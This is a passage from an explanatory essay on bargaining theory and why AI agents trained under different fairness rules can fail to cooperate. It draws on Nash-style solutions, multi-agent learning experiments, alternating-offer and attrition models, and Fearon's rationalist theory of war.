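| Nash | 33% | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38% | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Egalitarian | 61% | 7.8 | 7.8 |

None of the four picks the 50–50 split that many people would probably suggest first.

### The axioms that separate them

Theorists defend a rule by listing properties (axioms) that any reasonable rule should have and showing that theirs has them. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) compares the four rules on five such properties. All four rules are efficient and impartial (swapping the agents' names swaps their payoffs and changes nothing else), but they differ on the other three properties.

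| Property | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to how each agent's utility is measured | no | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Resource monotonicity | no | no | yes | yes |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the rule did not pick should leave its choice unchanged. Both rules gave A less than half of the resource. If A turns out to be unable to use more than half, the Nash rule still gives it 33 per cent. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's share drops from 38 to 27 per cent, because A's best possible gain has fallen from 10 to about 7.1.

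Resource monotonicity requires that no agent end up worse off when some outcomes become more valuable and none become less so. The Nash rule violates it. Suppose B finds a better way to use the resource, which raises its utility to 40(1 − √s), up to a ceiling of 20. B now does at least as well as before under every division, and A does exactly as well as before. Yet the Nash rule cuts A's share from 33 to 25 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule raises A's share to 44 per cent and the egalitarian rule raises it to 64, so both agents benefit from the improvement. The utilitarian rule violates monotonicity in a simpler case, where the resource becomes twice as valuable to B at every share and A's share falls from 6 per cent to under 2.

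Nash proved that his rule is the only one that combines efficiency, impartiality, invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. This result made the rule central to bargaining theory until the mid-1970s, when, according to *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents* (2010), the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules became serious rivals. Each of the four rules lacks at least one desirable property, so a dispute about rules is partly a dispute about which property to give up, which mathematics cannot settle.

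### Which rules compare one agent's utility with another's

Economists usually infer an agent's utility from its choices between gambles. These choices determine the utility numbers except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a divide in bargaining theory over what such numbers mean. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, they have no meaning beyond the agent's own choices. Under the egalitarian and utilitarian rules, they measure something real that can be compared between agents, such as willingness to pay. The egalitarian rule comes from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "interpersonal utility comparisons".

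In the resource example, suppose we measure B's utility in units twice as large, so that it becomes 10(1 − s). B would still make the same choices, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky shares would stay the same. But A's utilitarian share would rise from 6 to 25 per cent, and its egalitarian share would fall from 61 to 38 per cent. B therefore has an incentive to misreport its scale. It gets more under the utilitarian rule by claiming to value the resource highly, and more under the egalitarian rule by claiming to get little out of it.

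The scale is especially arbitrary for AI systems that maximise a reward, because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy. Two developers who wanted to use the utilitarian or the egalitarian rule would first have to agree on an exchange rate between their systems' rewards.

Using the Nash rule avoids that negotiation, but it may still involve comparing the parties' utilities. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes a textbook's claim that the Nash solution involves no interpersonal comparisons, and questions it. If B's utility is written as 8.66(1 − s), the utilitarian and egalitarian rules both give A 33 per cent, the same share as the Nash rule. One can therefore read the Nash rule as comparing utilities at an exchange rate derived from the problem itself, and the fairness of that rate is as open to dispute as that of any other.

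### How two fair-minded agents can end up with nothing

Suppose A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and claims 38 per cent, while B follows the Nash rule and claims 67 per cent. The claims add up to 105 per cent, so both get nothing. Neither agent is greedy, and they would have reached a deal if both had followed the same rule. If A follows the egalitarian rule and B the utilitarian one, the claims add up to 155 per cent.

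If A follows the Nash rule and B the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, their claims add up to 95 per cent, so both get what they ask for and 5 per cent goes to waste. With any two of the four rules, the claims clash when each agent follows the rule that favours it and leave something over when each follows the rule that favours the other. If developers picked rules without regard to their own interests, two agents with different rules would clash about half the time. They would clash more often if developers leaned towards rules that suit them. Human bargainers have leaned this way, as when students with unequal prizes argued for equal chances or for equal earnings.

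### Training agents on different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested whether this happens with learning algorithms. In their scenario, two developers, such as companies, train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without agreeing on norms beforehand. Stastny and colleagues sort the problems such systems could face into three types, which they illustrate with variants of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing if they choose different ones.

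| Type of problem | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric bargaining | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In pure coordination the players don't care which concert they attend, so they need no fairness rule. In the symmetric bargaining problem they do care, but every impartial rule allows the same answer, tossing a coin that both can see. In the asymmetric problem the rules give different answers. Bach has the higher total (5 against 4), Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player (2 against 1), and a coin toss maximises the product of the players' gains, giving them 3 and 1.5 on average. The rules still help exclude some outcomes. If one equilibrium gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial rule would pick the second. Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement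 for cases where developers have trained agents on inconsistent welfare functions. A welfare function is a formula, such as those behind the four rules, that scores how good an outcome is for the group.

They used two learning algorithms:

- Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which each learner takes into account how its own changes will affect what the other learns. Nobody gives it a welfare function.
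- A variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to hold down the opponent's reward. The agent cooperates until it detects a defection and then punishes for a time.

The two welfare functions for tit-for-tat were the total reward and that total minus a penalty for inequality between the players' recent rewards.

Four games served as tests. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, players on a grid get 1 for picking up any coin but lose 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour, so their combined payoff is highest when they leave each other's coins alone. The other two, a repeated version of the asymmetric concert game and a modified Coin Game, are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the modified Coin Game, the two players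 can collect a shared coin only by stepping on it together, and one player benefits more from it. Each also has a private coin that only it can collect. Always collecting the shared coin maximises their combined payoff, but an agent that cares about equality will want the less favoured player to take its private coin now and then without being punished.

The researchers then compared self-play, in which agents that trained together play each other, with cross-play, in which they meet agents from separate training runs. They scored each pair by how much of the possible gain in welfare it achieved, using whichever welfare function gave that pair the highest score, so any outcome that was optimal under one of the functions got full marks.

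In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents usually cooperated with strangers. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the strangers shared a welfare function and steeply when they did not. LOLA agents were given no fairness rule, but in the repeated concert game, different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate.

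The tit-for-tat scores in the modified Coin Game show how the failure depends on which agent uses which rule. The best possible score is 1.

| One player's welfare function | Other player: total reward | Other player: inequality-averse | Other player: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total reward** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

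With different rules, a pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. The explanation is probably the same as in the resource example. If the favoured player cares only about the total and the other cares about equality, the other will take private coins that the favoured player regards as off limits. If they swap rules, the favoured player would let its partner take private coins, but the partner never tries to. Stastny and colleagues found that the tit-for-tat agent sometimes classified an opponent's actions as defection, and punished them, when the opponent was only following a different impartial rule.

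This is a small experiment from a workshop paper, and some of its choices may have sharpened the contrast. The researchers discarded runs in which an agent trained to maximise the total learned the egalitarian outcome instead. In the modified Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian policies, and the ones labelled "utilitarian" differed from them so little that pairing the two added few failures. All the agents also had correct information about each other's rewards. Real developers might not share that information, which would probably make agreement harder.

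### Why flexible agents invite exploitation

An agent that can follow more than one rule can avoid the clash. Stastny and colleagues gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable rules, each a welfare function. The agent starts with one and picks again from the set if its opponent seems to be following a different acceptable rule. It punishes only if the opponent's actions fit none of the acceptable rules. In the repeated concert game, coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. In the modified Coin Game, making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

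But an agent that accepts either rule will always end up following the inequality-averse rule when the other agent accepts only that one. A developer can therefore gain by building a stubborn agent. The payoffs below are averages for the asymmetric concert game at δ = 0.96, the discount factor in the experiment, assuming that a flexible agent picks a concert at random until the players match, then stays with it.

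| First player's payoff, then second's | Second insists on Stravinsky | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| **First insists on Bach** | 0, 0 | 3.8, 1.0 |
| **First accepts either** | 1.9, 1.9 | 2.9, 1.4 |

Each developer does best to build a stubborn agent if the other builds a flexible one, and a flexible agent if the other builds a stubborn one. The developers therefore face their own bargaining problem, with two equilibria, each favouring a different developer. If both build stubborn agents, they get nothing. Flexibility makes a breakdown less likely, but the developers' interests still conflict.

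Cleverer agents cannot fully avoid this loss. Suppose A's policy is half of an equilibrium under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and B's is half of an equilibrium under the Nash rule. A gets 33 per cent of the resource in B's equilibrium. If A could get more from B's policy by behaving differently, that would not be an equilibrium. So A's policy can get at most 33 per cent from B's, and by the same reasoning B's can get at most 62 per cent from A's. At least 5 per cent is wasted. If A uses the egalitarian rule and B the utilitarian rule, the limits are 6 per cent for A and 39 per cent for B, so more than half is lost. An agent could exceed these limits only by using a policy that others could exploit. In the paper's appendix, this conclusion follows from a similar bound and holds even if the agents can communicate.

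Without a procedure for handling clashes, the outcome can be much worse than the limit. The paper proves that, in a class of repeated games, some policies that are optimal under their own welfare functions end up punishing each other indefinitely, because each treats the other's first unfamiliar move as a deviation. In the sharing game, two grim-trigger agents that start with clashing claims of 7 would seize from each other forever.

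An agent can limit exploitation and still reach some deals by rejecting unfair offers only some of the time. A later section examines this approach.

### Later attempts to choose a rule

If developers could agree on one rule in advance, their agents would not need to be flexible. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists consistency with the Nash solution and leaving no party worse off than without a deal as core requirements for a trustworthy negotiating agent. It also warns that models trained on records of real negotiations reproduce the biases and unequal power in those records. A standard rule would help with that, but only if other developers adopt it too, and those who prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can also support their choice with reasonable axioms.

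Many learning algorithms try to make agents fair by penalising differences in raw reward. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) points out that in asymmetric games two agents can behave identically and still get different rewards because of their roles. An agent that dislikes inequality may then defect to close the gap, even though neither agent behaved badly. The paper proposes rescaling each agent's reward to that agent's own range, from the defective to the cooperative end, before comparing rewards. This removes the arbitrary units, much as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does, but it leaves open how to choose a split from the rescaled rewards. In the resource example, if both agents' utilities run from 0 to 10, equalising them gives A 38 per cent and maximising their total gives A 25 per cent.

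Sometimes the game itself narrows the options. Shedlezki and Agmon (2026), in *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs*, study two travellers who each want to arrive as early as possible and can save time by passing certain points together. They prove that an equilibrium always exists. For each meeting point, they also show that at most one equilibrium in which cooperation ends there is worth considering, because no other is better for both travellers. The travellers can quickly list these candidates and use a bargaining rule to choose one. A short list can make similar rules agree. If A's share of the resource had to be 10, 35 or 60 per cent, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would both pick 35, but the utilitarian rule would still pick 10 and the egalitarian rule 60.

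Language models often fall back on an equal split. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over shared resources for projects with different needs. They asked for identical quantities in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and 48.8 per cent of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. A shared habit of splitting equally can prevent clashes, but here the models often settled on it without finding out what each side needed. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found, across 160 buying and selling tasks, that models agree easily but struggle to reach deals that are both efficient and equitable. These models seem more prone to poor agreements than to the deadlock Stastny and colleagues observed. We cannot tell from either result how models would behave if their developers had trained them to insist on different rules.

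The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute where several of the 2021 paper's authors worked, now has an agenda for safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. One advantage, according to the agenda, is that agents can adopt such changes without first agreeing on what is fair.

### When agreeing on the rule is not enough

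In 2020 Jesse Clifton argued that agents can fail to cooperate even if their developers agree on a welfare function. He identified two problems, which he called equilibrium selection and prior selection.

The equilibrium selection problem arises because many pairs of strategies can be optimal by the same standard. Suppose the developers of A and B both want an equal split, but only 7–3 and 3–7 are workable, so the agents must take turns. Each developer trains its agent to take the larger share in odd periods. Both agents then claim 7 in the first period and get 2 each. If they keep to their schedules, both claim 3 in the second period, and 4 units go to waste. They average about 2.5 each instead of 5. Differences in how agents punish can cause similar trouble. If A serves two periods of penance after an accidental seizure but B's strategy requires three, B will treat A's return to normal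 as a new offence.

Researchers have found this problem even among AI systems with identical goals. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) explains that agents trained together often develop arbitrary conventions that are useless with other partners. Researchers on zero-shot coordination try to prevent this by having developers agree on a learning rule, train their agents separately and then test them together. But in some games, no solution stands out to every agent. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes one such game, in which success depends largely on players sharing arbitrary conventions.

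The prior selection problem concerns what agents believe before they have evidence about each other. Suppose B demands 3 units from A and threatens to do damage that would lose A 8. A doesn't know whether B has really bound itself to carry out the threat. If A thinks the probability is p, it would lose 8p on average by refusing, so it should give in only if p is more than 3/8. B can bind itself, but carrying out the threat would hurt B too, so it will bind itself only if it expects A to give in. If B believes that A puts p at 50 per cent, B will bind itself. But if A puts p at 20 per cent, A will refuse and B will carry out the threat. They would have avoided this if both had started from the same estimate, because A would have given in at 50 per cent and B would not have made the threat at 20 per cent. Agents who share a standard of fairness can still have different priors, and both priors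 may be reasonable given how little the agents know about each other.

Clifton suggested that developers could agree on more than a welfare function. They could build a single agent together, or choose strategies that form an equilibrium. If that is too much, they could at least agree on procedures for high-stakes encounters, including how to choose among equilibria and how to form a common prior. For the prior, Clifton proposed that developers agree on a way to score how well different beliefs fit the data that both agents can see, and have the agents adopt the belief with the best score. Averaging the beliefs that the agents report would not work well, because A would gain by understating how credible it finds B's threat. A critic replied that developers who can coordinate this closely could deploy one agent. The procedures for high-stakes encounters require less coordination, but developers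 still have to agree on them before their agents meet.

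## Why patient agents may hold out longer

Agents that share no rule for dividing the surplus can still haggle over it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that under certain conditions the agents' patience determines who gets what, and that they agree on the first offer. For years before that, it was thought that little could be predicted from theory about how haggling would end, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that economists tended to attribute the result to a vague "bargaining ability". Under some conditions other than Rubinstein's, patience makes agents hold out longer.

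### Alternating offers

Two agents, A and B, are dividing a surplus of size 1. A proposes a division. B either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal one period later. They take turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both have the discount factor δ, and neither gets any of the surplus until they agree.

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, points out that any division is a Nash equilibrium of this game, because each agent can plan to insist on a given share forever. But the insistence is not credible. Suppose B plans to refuse anything under 7 in the sharing game, and A offers 6.9. If B refuses, it gets 2 this period and at best 7 from the next period on, which averages 6.5 at δ = 0.9. So B should take the 6.9, and A, knowing this, has no reason to offer 7.

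Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats and leaves only one division here. The shortest proof is by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M and m be the most and the least that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium.

- A responder that refuses becomes the proposer and gets at most M next period, which is worth δM now. It will therefore accept anything above δM, so the proposer can keep at least 1 − δM. Hence m ≥ 1 − δM.
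- A responder that refuses gets at least m next period, so it will not accept less than δm. Hence M ≤ 1 − δm.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives m ≥ 1 − δ(1 − δm), which rearranges to m ≥ 1/(1 + δ). The reverse substitution gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ). Since M cannot be smaller than m, both equal 1/(1 + δ). The proposer gets that share and the responder gets the rest, δ/(1 + δ).

The agents agree immediately because a proposer gains nothing by asking for more. The other agent would refuse, and in the next period the proposer would become the responder and get the smaller share of a pie that had lost value.

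In the sharing game, the agents bargain over a surplus of 6, and each gets 2 per period while they talk. If A proposes first, it gets 2 + 6/(1 + δ), which is 5.16 at δ = 0.9 and 5.02 at δ = 0.99. A's advantage comes from B's dislike of waiting, so the advantage disappears as δ approaches 1.

If the agents differ in patience, A's share as first proposer is (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_Aδ_B). With δ at 0.95 for A and 0.9 for B, A gets 69 per cent of the surplus if it proposes first and 66 per cent if B does. In this model an agent always gains by being more patient, as Binmore and colleagues note, but patience never delays the deal.

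### What the single answer rests on

Small changes to the model bring back many equilibria. In an example from Binmore and colleagues, two people must split a dollar into whole cents. If δ is above 0.99, any division can be the outcome, because someone who refuses to give up one more cent loses less than a cent by waiting. If A and B had to divide their 10 units into whole numbers, then once δ passed 5/6, the outcome could be any split that they could later enforce.

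The three economists think that people can usually divide money more finely than they perceive time, so the problem should seldom arise. That is less certain for software. Two programs that discount the future by 10 per cent a year and exchange an offer every second lose about three billionths of the surplus with each refusal. They would avoid the problem only if they could divide the surplus more finely than that.

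The outcome also depends on the kind of loss that waiting causes. Suppose each agent loses a fixed amount for every period of talks instead of discounting. The first proposer gets the entire pie if its loss per period is lower than the other agent's, but only an amount equal to the other's loss if its own is higher. If the two losses are equal and small, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the agents refuse offers for a while even though each knows everything about the other.

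An agent's alternatives to a deal also affect the split, depending on when the agent can use them. Suppose again that B can get 4 per period without an agreement. The split is close to 4–6 if B collects 4 in every period of the talks. If B collects 2 during the talks and can get 4 only by leaving for good, the split stays near 5–5, because B does better by staying and A knows it. This result assumes that B can leave only after refusing an offer from A. Shaked found that there are several equilibria if B can instead leave after A refuses an offer from B. In some of them A believes B when it calls an offer final, and in others A does not.

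Ray shows that with three or more agents, there can be more than one equilibrium even when they make offers in an orderly way. If whoever refuses a proposal makes the next one, the others can reward an agent for refusing an unwelcome proposal by letting it take the whole pie a period later. With n agents, this works when δ exceeds 1/(n − 1), so three agents need only value the next period at more than half of this one. With two agents, δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Where the threat works, it can support many different outcomes, including wasteful ones.

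The order of moves is another assumption. In *Simultaneous Offers*, Dekel (1990) studied a two-period model in which both sides make offers at the same time. When both sides are patient enough, the efficient outcomes fail forward induction, a demanding test of rationality in which players interpret each other's past moves as purposeful. The model describes bargaining through a representative with limited flexibility, who can cause wasteful delays.

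Rubinstein's agents also know each other's preferences. In *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), Rubinstein dropped this assumption by letting one player be either of two types, without the other knowing which. The class of equilibria he considered still typically contains only one, but which one depends on what the uninformed player believed at the start.

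Finally, A and B can contribute or seize while they bargain, whereas the agents in Rubinstein's model can only talk. How much A and B lose by waiting may then depend on how they treat each other in the meantime, and they can make that treatment depend on who has asked for what. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995), players play an ordinary game in every period without an agreement. Busch and Wen found that patient players can have many equilibria, some with delay, although certain games still produce one immediate agreement. How long the delay could last depended on the payoffs during disagreement, not on the discount factor.

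Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, let either player accept the other's current offer at any moment, and an accepted offer binds both from then on. A folk theorem still applies to the efficient divisions, so letting the agents negotiate does not by itself solve the problem of many equilibria.

### A standoff over 7 and 3

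In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) modeled two governments that first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with grim trigger as the punishment. He showed that patience makes agreements easier to enforce but also causes delay, because it gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms. This complicates the argument, made by earlier scholars of international relations, that a long "shadow of the future" makes cooperation more likely.

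The bargaining phase of Fearon's model is a war of attrition. There are only two possible deals, each side prefers a different one, and both lose out until one gives way. Suppose the deals for A and B are 7–3 and 3–7. Neither is enforceable unless δ is at least 0.875, since below that the agent with 3 would rather seize. Fearon expects serious bargaining only when a deal would be enforceable, because there is no point in holding out for a promise that the other side will break. A and B therefore have reason to hold out only if δ is at least 0.875.

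Each agent insists on 7 and offers 3, and both get 2 while they wait. It is easiest to let time run continuously, with a discount rate r that corresponds to δ = e⁻ʳ. That makes r about 0.105 at δ = 0.9 and about 0.010 at δ = 0.99. Suppose B concedes at rate λ, meaning that in a very short time dt it gives way with probability λdt. By holding out for that long, A forgoes the 3 it could have had and gets 2, a loss of dt. In return it has a chance λdt of getting 7 instead of 3 forever, a gain worth 4/r today. A will randomise between conceding and waiting only if the two sides balance:

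λ × 4/r = 1, so λ = r/4.

A must concede at the same rate to keep B indifferent. The standoff therefore ends at a combined rate of r/2 and lasts 2/r periods on average, which is about 19 periods at δ = 0.9 and 199 at δ = 0.99. At δ = 0.99, each agent has a quarter of a per cent chance of conceding in any one period.

Each agent is always willing to concede, and conceding immediately would bring it an average of 3, so it also expects 3 from the standoff. Together the agents expect 6 out of 10, so the standoff loses them 4 units, or two thirds of the surplus. This fraction is the same at both discount factors because a more patient agent waits longer but loses less from each period of waiting.

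More patience can still increase the waste by making more extreme demands enforceable. The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of deals.

| Each agent claims / offers | Rate at which each concedes | Expected delay at δ = 0.9 | Expected delay at δ = 0.99 | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 4 | r | 5 periods | 50 periods | 33% |
| 7 / 3 | r/4 | 19 periods | 199 periods | 67% |
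| 7.9 / 2.1 | r/58 | not enforceable | about 2,890 periods | 97% |

There are other equilibria besides the standoff. If B is certain that A will never give way, B does best to concede at once, and if B is going to concede at once, A has no reason to give way. So the agents can agree on 7–3 without delay or, with the roles reversed, on 3–7. There are also equilibria in between. For example, B may concede at the very start with probability one half, and if B doesn't, the agents settle into the same standoff. A then expects 5 and B expects 3, so they lose a third of the surplus. The equilibrium that loses the most surplus is the one in which A and B follow the same strategy, and it is a natural worry when two agents have no way to tell which should yield. They could avoid the wait by following a precedent or tossing a coin.

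Even in the most wasteful equilibrium, a dispute may end quickly if the sides lose enough by going without a deal. In one of Fearon's examples, winning the dispute is worth 20 per cent more than losing it, and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. They settle within a year 63 per cent of the time. Leaders also have less reason to hold out if the deal will matter only for a short time.

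He also worked out a version in which neither side knows how much the other loses by waiting. Each side loses between 1 and 2 per unit of time, and the prize is worth 1 per unit of time. The sides that lose least hold out longest. At r = 0.1, a side that loses 2 gives in immediately, one that loses 1.5 gives in after about 4 periods, and one that loses 1.1 after about 17. Holding out becomes a way for a side to show that it loses little by waiting. When waiting does less harm, holding out for a given time is weaker evidence of this, so sides have to hold out for longer, and the expected delay again grows in proportion to 1/r.

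Fearon's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. He defends it by noting that political leaders may find it very hard to assemble domestic support for each new offer. Software agents would rarely face that difficulty, and A or B could propose 5–5 in the first period. When bargainers can propose any deal in between and know each other's preferences, most models predict immediate agreement, however patient they are. But if each agent has private information, tough agents in some equilibria still refuse reasonable offers to show that they are tough. In some of these equilibria, the expected delay grows without limit as the loss from waiting falls towards zero.

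### Trade rounds and missiles

Fearon looked for such standoffs in the history of trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, which ended in May 1967, the key concessions came only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. Until then, the Americans waited to be sure that they could extract nothing more from the others, who hoped that the United States needed a deal too much to let the talks fail. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments bargained so hard because they expected the resulting agreement to bind them.

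Arms control shows both phases of the model. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors, so neither side could check the other's compliance, and little serious bargaining took place. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere avoided the problem because each side could easily detect the other's tests. Satellites then made it possible to count missiles. In the SALT I negotiations that followed, the main obstacle was settling who would back down on the number and placement of missile defences and on which missiles to count.

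Fearon interprets even the stalemate of the 1950s partly as a war of attrition. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that American military potential was therefore a source of bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles considered the arms race expensive but expected the Soviets to tire of it first.

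Fearon could not measure how much leaders discounted the future, so as a rough substitute he compared agreements by how long the parties expected them to last. Disputes over borders and constitutions, where the parties expect a settlement to last for generations, often drag on and do great harm, while governments quickly agree on short-lived matters such as joint intervention in currency markets. These cases make it plausible that governments hold out for better terms, but they are weak evidence that patience is the reason, because the disputes differ in many other ways. Fearon accepts that technical complexity and domestic politics also cause delay. In a civil war, the winner's inability to make a believable promise to share power may matter more than haggling over terms.

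Governments that expect cheating do not negotiate seriously, so historians who study negotiations mostly see cases where enforcement looked feasible. Because of this selection effect, disputes over terms will seem to be the main obstacle in those cases, even if fear of cheating stopped governments from negotiating many other deals.

When more than two governments bargain, one that holds out risks being left out. During talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to form their own free-trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. Fearon notes that this risk works much like impatience, since a party values future gains less if it may not be there to receive them. But the risk restrains only parties that the others can do without, so it would not help if the agents needed every member of the group.

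### What a few stubborn opponents change

Abreu and Pearce recover a single prediction by assuming that each player has a small chance of being irrationally stubborn. A stubborn player follows a fixed plan, such as "demand 5, accept nothing less, and seize until the other agrees". A rational player can imitate a stubborn one in the hope that the other will give way. This idea comes from earlier work, including a 2000 model by Abreu and Faruk Gul in which the players only bargain. Abreu and Pearce extended it to players who also act while they bargain.

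Suppose A demands 5 and B demands 7, and each thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other is truly stubborn. Each gets 2 per period while they wait. B would get 5 by conceding, so it loses 3 per period by waiting, and winning would bring it only 2 more than conceding. A would get 3 by conceding, so it loses 1 per period by waiting, and winning would also bring it 2 more. A rational B will therefore keep waiting only if A seems likely to give way soon. By the same balancing as before, A must concede at rate 1.5r and B at only 0.5r.

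Because of this difference, B's suspicion that A is stubborn grows three times as fast as A's suspicion of B, since a rational A would probably have conceded early. A rational agent gives up as soon as it is certain that the other is stubborn, so in equilibrium both suspicions must reach certainty at the same moment. This requires B to concede at the very start with probability 1 − (1/1,000)^(2/3), or 99 per cent, so that if it holds out, A immediately becomes much more suspicious of it. A therefore almost always gets its 5 at once, and the probability of this approaches certainty as the chance of stubbornness shrinks.

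In the general result, the winning demand comes from Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining with threats. Each player chooses how to act while there is no agreement. These actions determine the disagreement payoffs, and the Nash rule then gives the division. In the sharing game, seizing is the best threat for both agents, which leads to disagreement payoffs of 2 each and a 5–5 split. Each agent can secure almost 5 by imitating the stubborn type that demands 5. Together these guarantees account for nearly all 10 units, so the agents can lose very little to delay.

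The result requires contracts that bind both players forever. When A offers B such a contract, B knows exactly what it will get by accepting. Without contracts, two players who reveal that they are rational are back in the original repeated game with all its equilibria, and folk theorems generally still hold when stubborn types are added. Abreu and Pearce also assume that a stubborn player announces its plan truthfully at the start. A rational player may announce a plan and later abandon it, but its opponent always knows which stubborn type it might be facing.

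Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, removed that announcement and found that the model may no longer give a single prediction. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If the only stubborn type is a tough one that defects and demands 1 forever, both rational players get 1. Wolitzky then added a soft type, which starts out the same way but gives in at a random time. Of every K players who look stubborn, one is tough and K − 1 are soft.

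Imitating the tough type now yields little. The opponent sees a player refusing to budge, thinks the player is probably soft, and waits for it to give in. The opponent becomes sure that it faces a tough player only after a time of (ln K)/r, which is about 22 periods with K = 10 and δ = 0.9. Because of this delay, the eventual payoff of 1 has a present value of only 1/K, or 0.1. A rational player cannot count on more than 0.1 by acting tough, so it may accept almost any offer. Every division that gives each player between 0.1 and 1.9 is therefore possible in equilibrium. On the scale of the sharing game, this range is 2.3 to 7.7.

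Wolitzky proved that this can happen whatever stubborn types the players initially consider possible. It is enough to add soft types and make the original types up to K times rarer, while keeping the overall chance of facing a player with a fixed plan the same. The prediction therefore depends on how common the types are relative to each other, so someone who knows only that A and B might be stubborn cannot rule out any efficient division that gives both more than their minmax payoffs. If B has seen many agents hold firm for 20 periods and then give in, B may respond to a stubborn demand for 5 by just waiting for the 21st period.

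## How a dispute over shares becomes a fight

A and B lose potential gains while they hold out for better terms, but they could also fight, which would destroy things. If both can foresee the damage, they should prefer to settle on a division that reflects how the fight would probably have ended. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom infer that to explain a war, one has to explain why the two sides did not settle, as well as pointing to a contested territory or a lopsided balance of power.

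*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two people dividing $100. They can instead fight for the whole sum, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. If we call them A and B and scale the prize down to 10 units, fighting costs each of them 2 and is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to each on average. Both therefore prefer any split between 3–7 and 7–3 to a fight. In general, if A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the agents fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. This bargaining range is as wide as the combined cost of fighting. Making A stronger moves the range in A's favour without closing it.

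The argument assumes that the agents do not enjoy gambling with the prize and that they can divide it finely. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold for governments, since they can add side payments, take turns or draw lots when the prize itself cannot be divided finely. This leaves two main reasons rational governments might fight. They may have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

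*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) takes up the same puzzle for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of their series that classifies the causes of conflict, Clifton keeps both of Fearon's reasons and adds miscoordination, which occurs chiefly when agents bind themselves to incompatible demands.

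### What B will not admit

Suppose A makes B one offer of a share of 10 units, and the two fight if B refuses. A fight leaves A with 2 units. A thinks there is a 0.7 probability that B is weak and would accept 2, and a 0.3 probability that B is strong and would rather fight than take less than 4.

- If A offers 2, it expects 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2.
- If A offers 4, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A gets 6.

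So A offers 2 and runs a 30 per cent risk of a fight. If B is strong, they fight, and A ends up with 2 and B with 4. A 6–4 split would have given A three times as much and B the same amount. A would make the safe offer only if it thought the probability that B was strong was above one third.

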